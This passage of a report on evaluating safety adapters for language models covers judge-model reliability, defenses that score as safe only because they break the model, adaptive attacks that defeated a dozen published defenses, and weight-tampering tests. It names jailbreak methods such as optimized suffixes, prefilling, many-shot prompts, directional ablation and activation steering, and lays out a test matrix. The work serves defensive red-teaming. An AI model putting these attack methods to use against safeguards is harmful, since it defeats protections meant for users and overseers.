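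More capable judges didn't necessarily agree with human labels more often. On the same 200 answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with the labels 91% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 only 82%. Llama-Guard-2-8B, the classifier Mou and colleagues used, agreed 84.5% of the time.

Refusal-phrase lists and judge models also make different mistakes. Brugere and colleagues used both to score two defended models' answers to 500 harmful prompts, then read the answers on which the methods disagreed. With INSEP, the methods disagreed on 54 answers, and in 37 of those the judge had labeled a harmful answer as a refusal. With ART, they disagreed on 180, and in 163 of those the phrase list had counted an evasive reply as compliance. Which method works better depends on how the model tends to answer.

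False alarms matter more when the tester reports the best of many attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless answers as harmful. If 96 independent attempts at the same request all produce harmless answers, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁹⁶, or 62%. An automated attack that optimizes the judge's score may also find answers that the judge wrongly scores as harmful. Nasr and colleagues warn about this, and they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

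### Broken models that look safe

A model can also get a low harm score because it fails to answer properly, not because it refuses. On six of the eight base models, some other defense had a lower harm score than INSEP, but that defense had damaged the model each time. AMRA, which edits the weights directly, scored 0.007 on Gemma-2-2B, but only 17% of the model's answers addressed the question. Circuit breakers, trained as a LoRA, scored 0.011 on Mistral-7B, but 38% of that model's answers were incoherent.

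Knowledge tests may not reveal the damage. The RepBend adapter that refused every harmless request on Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.763 on MMLU, compared with 0.764 for the base model. MMLU is multiple-choice, so a model can score well on it and still be useless in conversation. Brugere and colleagues therefore don't rely on MMLU alone in their composite score.

### What stronger tests found

Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defenses, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original papers. The new attacks exceeded 90% success against most of the 12. Against circuit breakers, the most relevant of these defenses here, an attacker model that learned from the results of its own attempts succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests using only text, whereas the earlier 100% result required control of the input embeddings.

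Circuit breakers may still be useful despite this result. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, and they tested whether each defense could be broken, not how much harder it made the attack. They also warn against comparing their figures across defenses, because the tests differed.

They draw several lessons for testing:

- Defenses with near-zero scores on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with a new attack.
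- Training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't protect against attacks outside that set. In earlier work on image classifiers, training helped only when it searched for new attacks as it went along.
- People still find attacks that automated searches miss. In one comparison, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and a group of human testers in all of them. More than 500 people took part in the competition, so the two sides didn't make equal efforts.

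Even thorough prompt tests can only set a lower limit on how badly a model might behave. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che and colleagues) suggests adding tests that change the model's weights or activations, much as engineers test a building with heavier loads than they expect. It compared five prompt attacks with six forms of tampering on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B trained by various methods to forget hazardous biology.

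The stronger of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much of that knowledge as the best public prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. It recovered at least as much as private prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute on 60. Fine-tuning therefore rarely underestimated how much prompts could recover. Disturbing the embeddings or activations predicted how well the public prompt attacks would work, but was less accurate for the private ones.

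It's unclear how far this carries over to safety adapters. Forgetting facts differs from learning to refuse, and the experiment compared training methods rather than adapters and full fine-tuning. A smaller experiment on jailbreaks used nine public models, eight of them trained to refuse. Fine-tuning attacks again tended to be stronger than prompt attacks, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation between the two kinds of attack.

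### What static tests are good for

Plain tests take little compute. A full run of AdvBench requires 520 answers, far fewer than the number of suffixes a GCG search tries for a single request. Plain tests are also easy to repeat, since a developer can send the same requests to every new version of a model and see which answers have changed, without the random variation of an attack search.

AdvBench scores are useful for catching regressions. They showed when an ordinary LoRA trained on harmless instructions had weakened a model's refusals, and when noisy preference data had left a safety adapter answering most harmful requests. A high score is good evidence that something has gone wrong, even without a resource-intensive attack to confirm it, but a low score is much weaker evidence that the adapter is safe.

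White-box tests can overstate the risk. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers, a model that fails these tests may still be hard for customers to attack. Chua and colleagues limited HARC's main tests to prompts for this reason, which is fair for a hosted model. The company should still know the white-box results, because weights can leak and some prompt attacks also weaken the refusal signal.

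### A test matrix for a safety adapter

A full test covers the base model, the base model with the adapter attached, and the merged model. The attacks should be optimized again for each version.

| Test | Base model | Adapter attached | Adapter merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | Two or more lists, none used in training | Same lists | Same lists |
| Optimized suffix | New search | New search of equal length, plus the base model's suffixes | New search, plus suffixes from the attached version |
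| Prefilling | Several openings and lengths | Same range, with the strongest chosen again | Same range, with the strongest chosen again |
| Many-shot prompts | From no examples to several hundred | Same range | Same range |
| Directional ablation | Estimate the direction and choose the layer | Repeat both, and also try the base model's direction | Repeat both, and also try the earlier directions |
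| Activation steering | Several strengths and layers, with random vectors as a control | New vectors, same range | New vectors, same range |
| Harmless requests | Over-refusal and coherence | Same requests | Same requests |
| Capability | Knowledge, conversation and the adapter's intended use | Same tests | Same tests |

If the developer merges the adapter at full strength and doesn't compress the model, the last column can be a quick check that the results match the attached version's. A developer who scales the adapter, compresses the model or adds other updates needs to run the full set of tests.

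When the adapter is a separate file, the base-model column also shows how much protection remains after an attacker with the weights turns the adapter off.

The report on the adapter should give the result for every attack and the number of attempts each had, identify the most successful attack, and state the share of requests on which at least one attack worked. Choosing the strongest attack on one set of requests and measuring it on another avoids overstating the success rate of an attack that did well by chance. The number of requests also matters, because five successes out of 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

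Training and attacks both involve chance, so each needs several random seeds, as in most of the INSEP comparison. Kumar and colleagues ran each attack only once on each trained adapter, so their error ranges don't include variation between runs of the same attack.

Running the five attacks in the matrix with three seeds each takes 15 runs on the base model and 45 on the attached adapter, not counting tests of a merged version. A developer who can't do that many runs could try every attack once on a small set of requests, then use the remaining runs for the two or three attacks that work best against the adapter.
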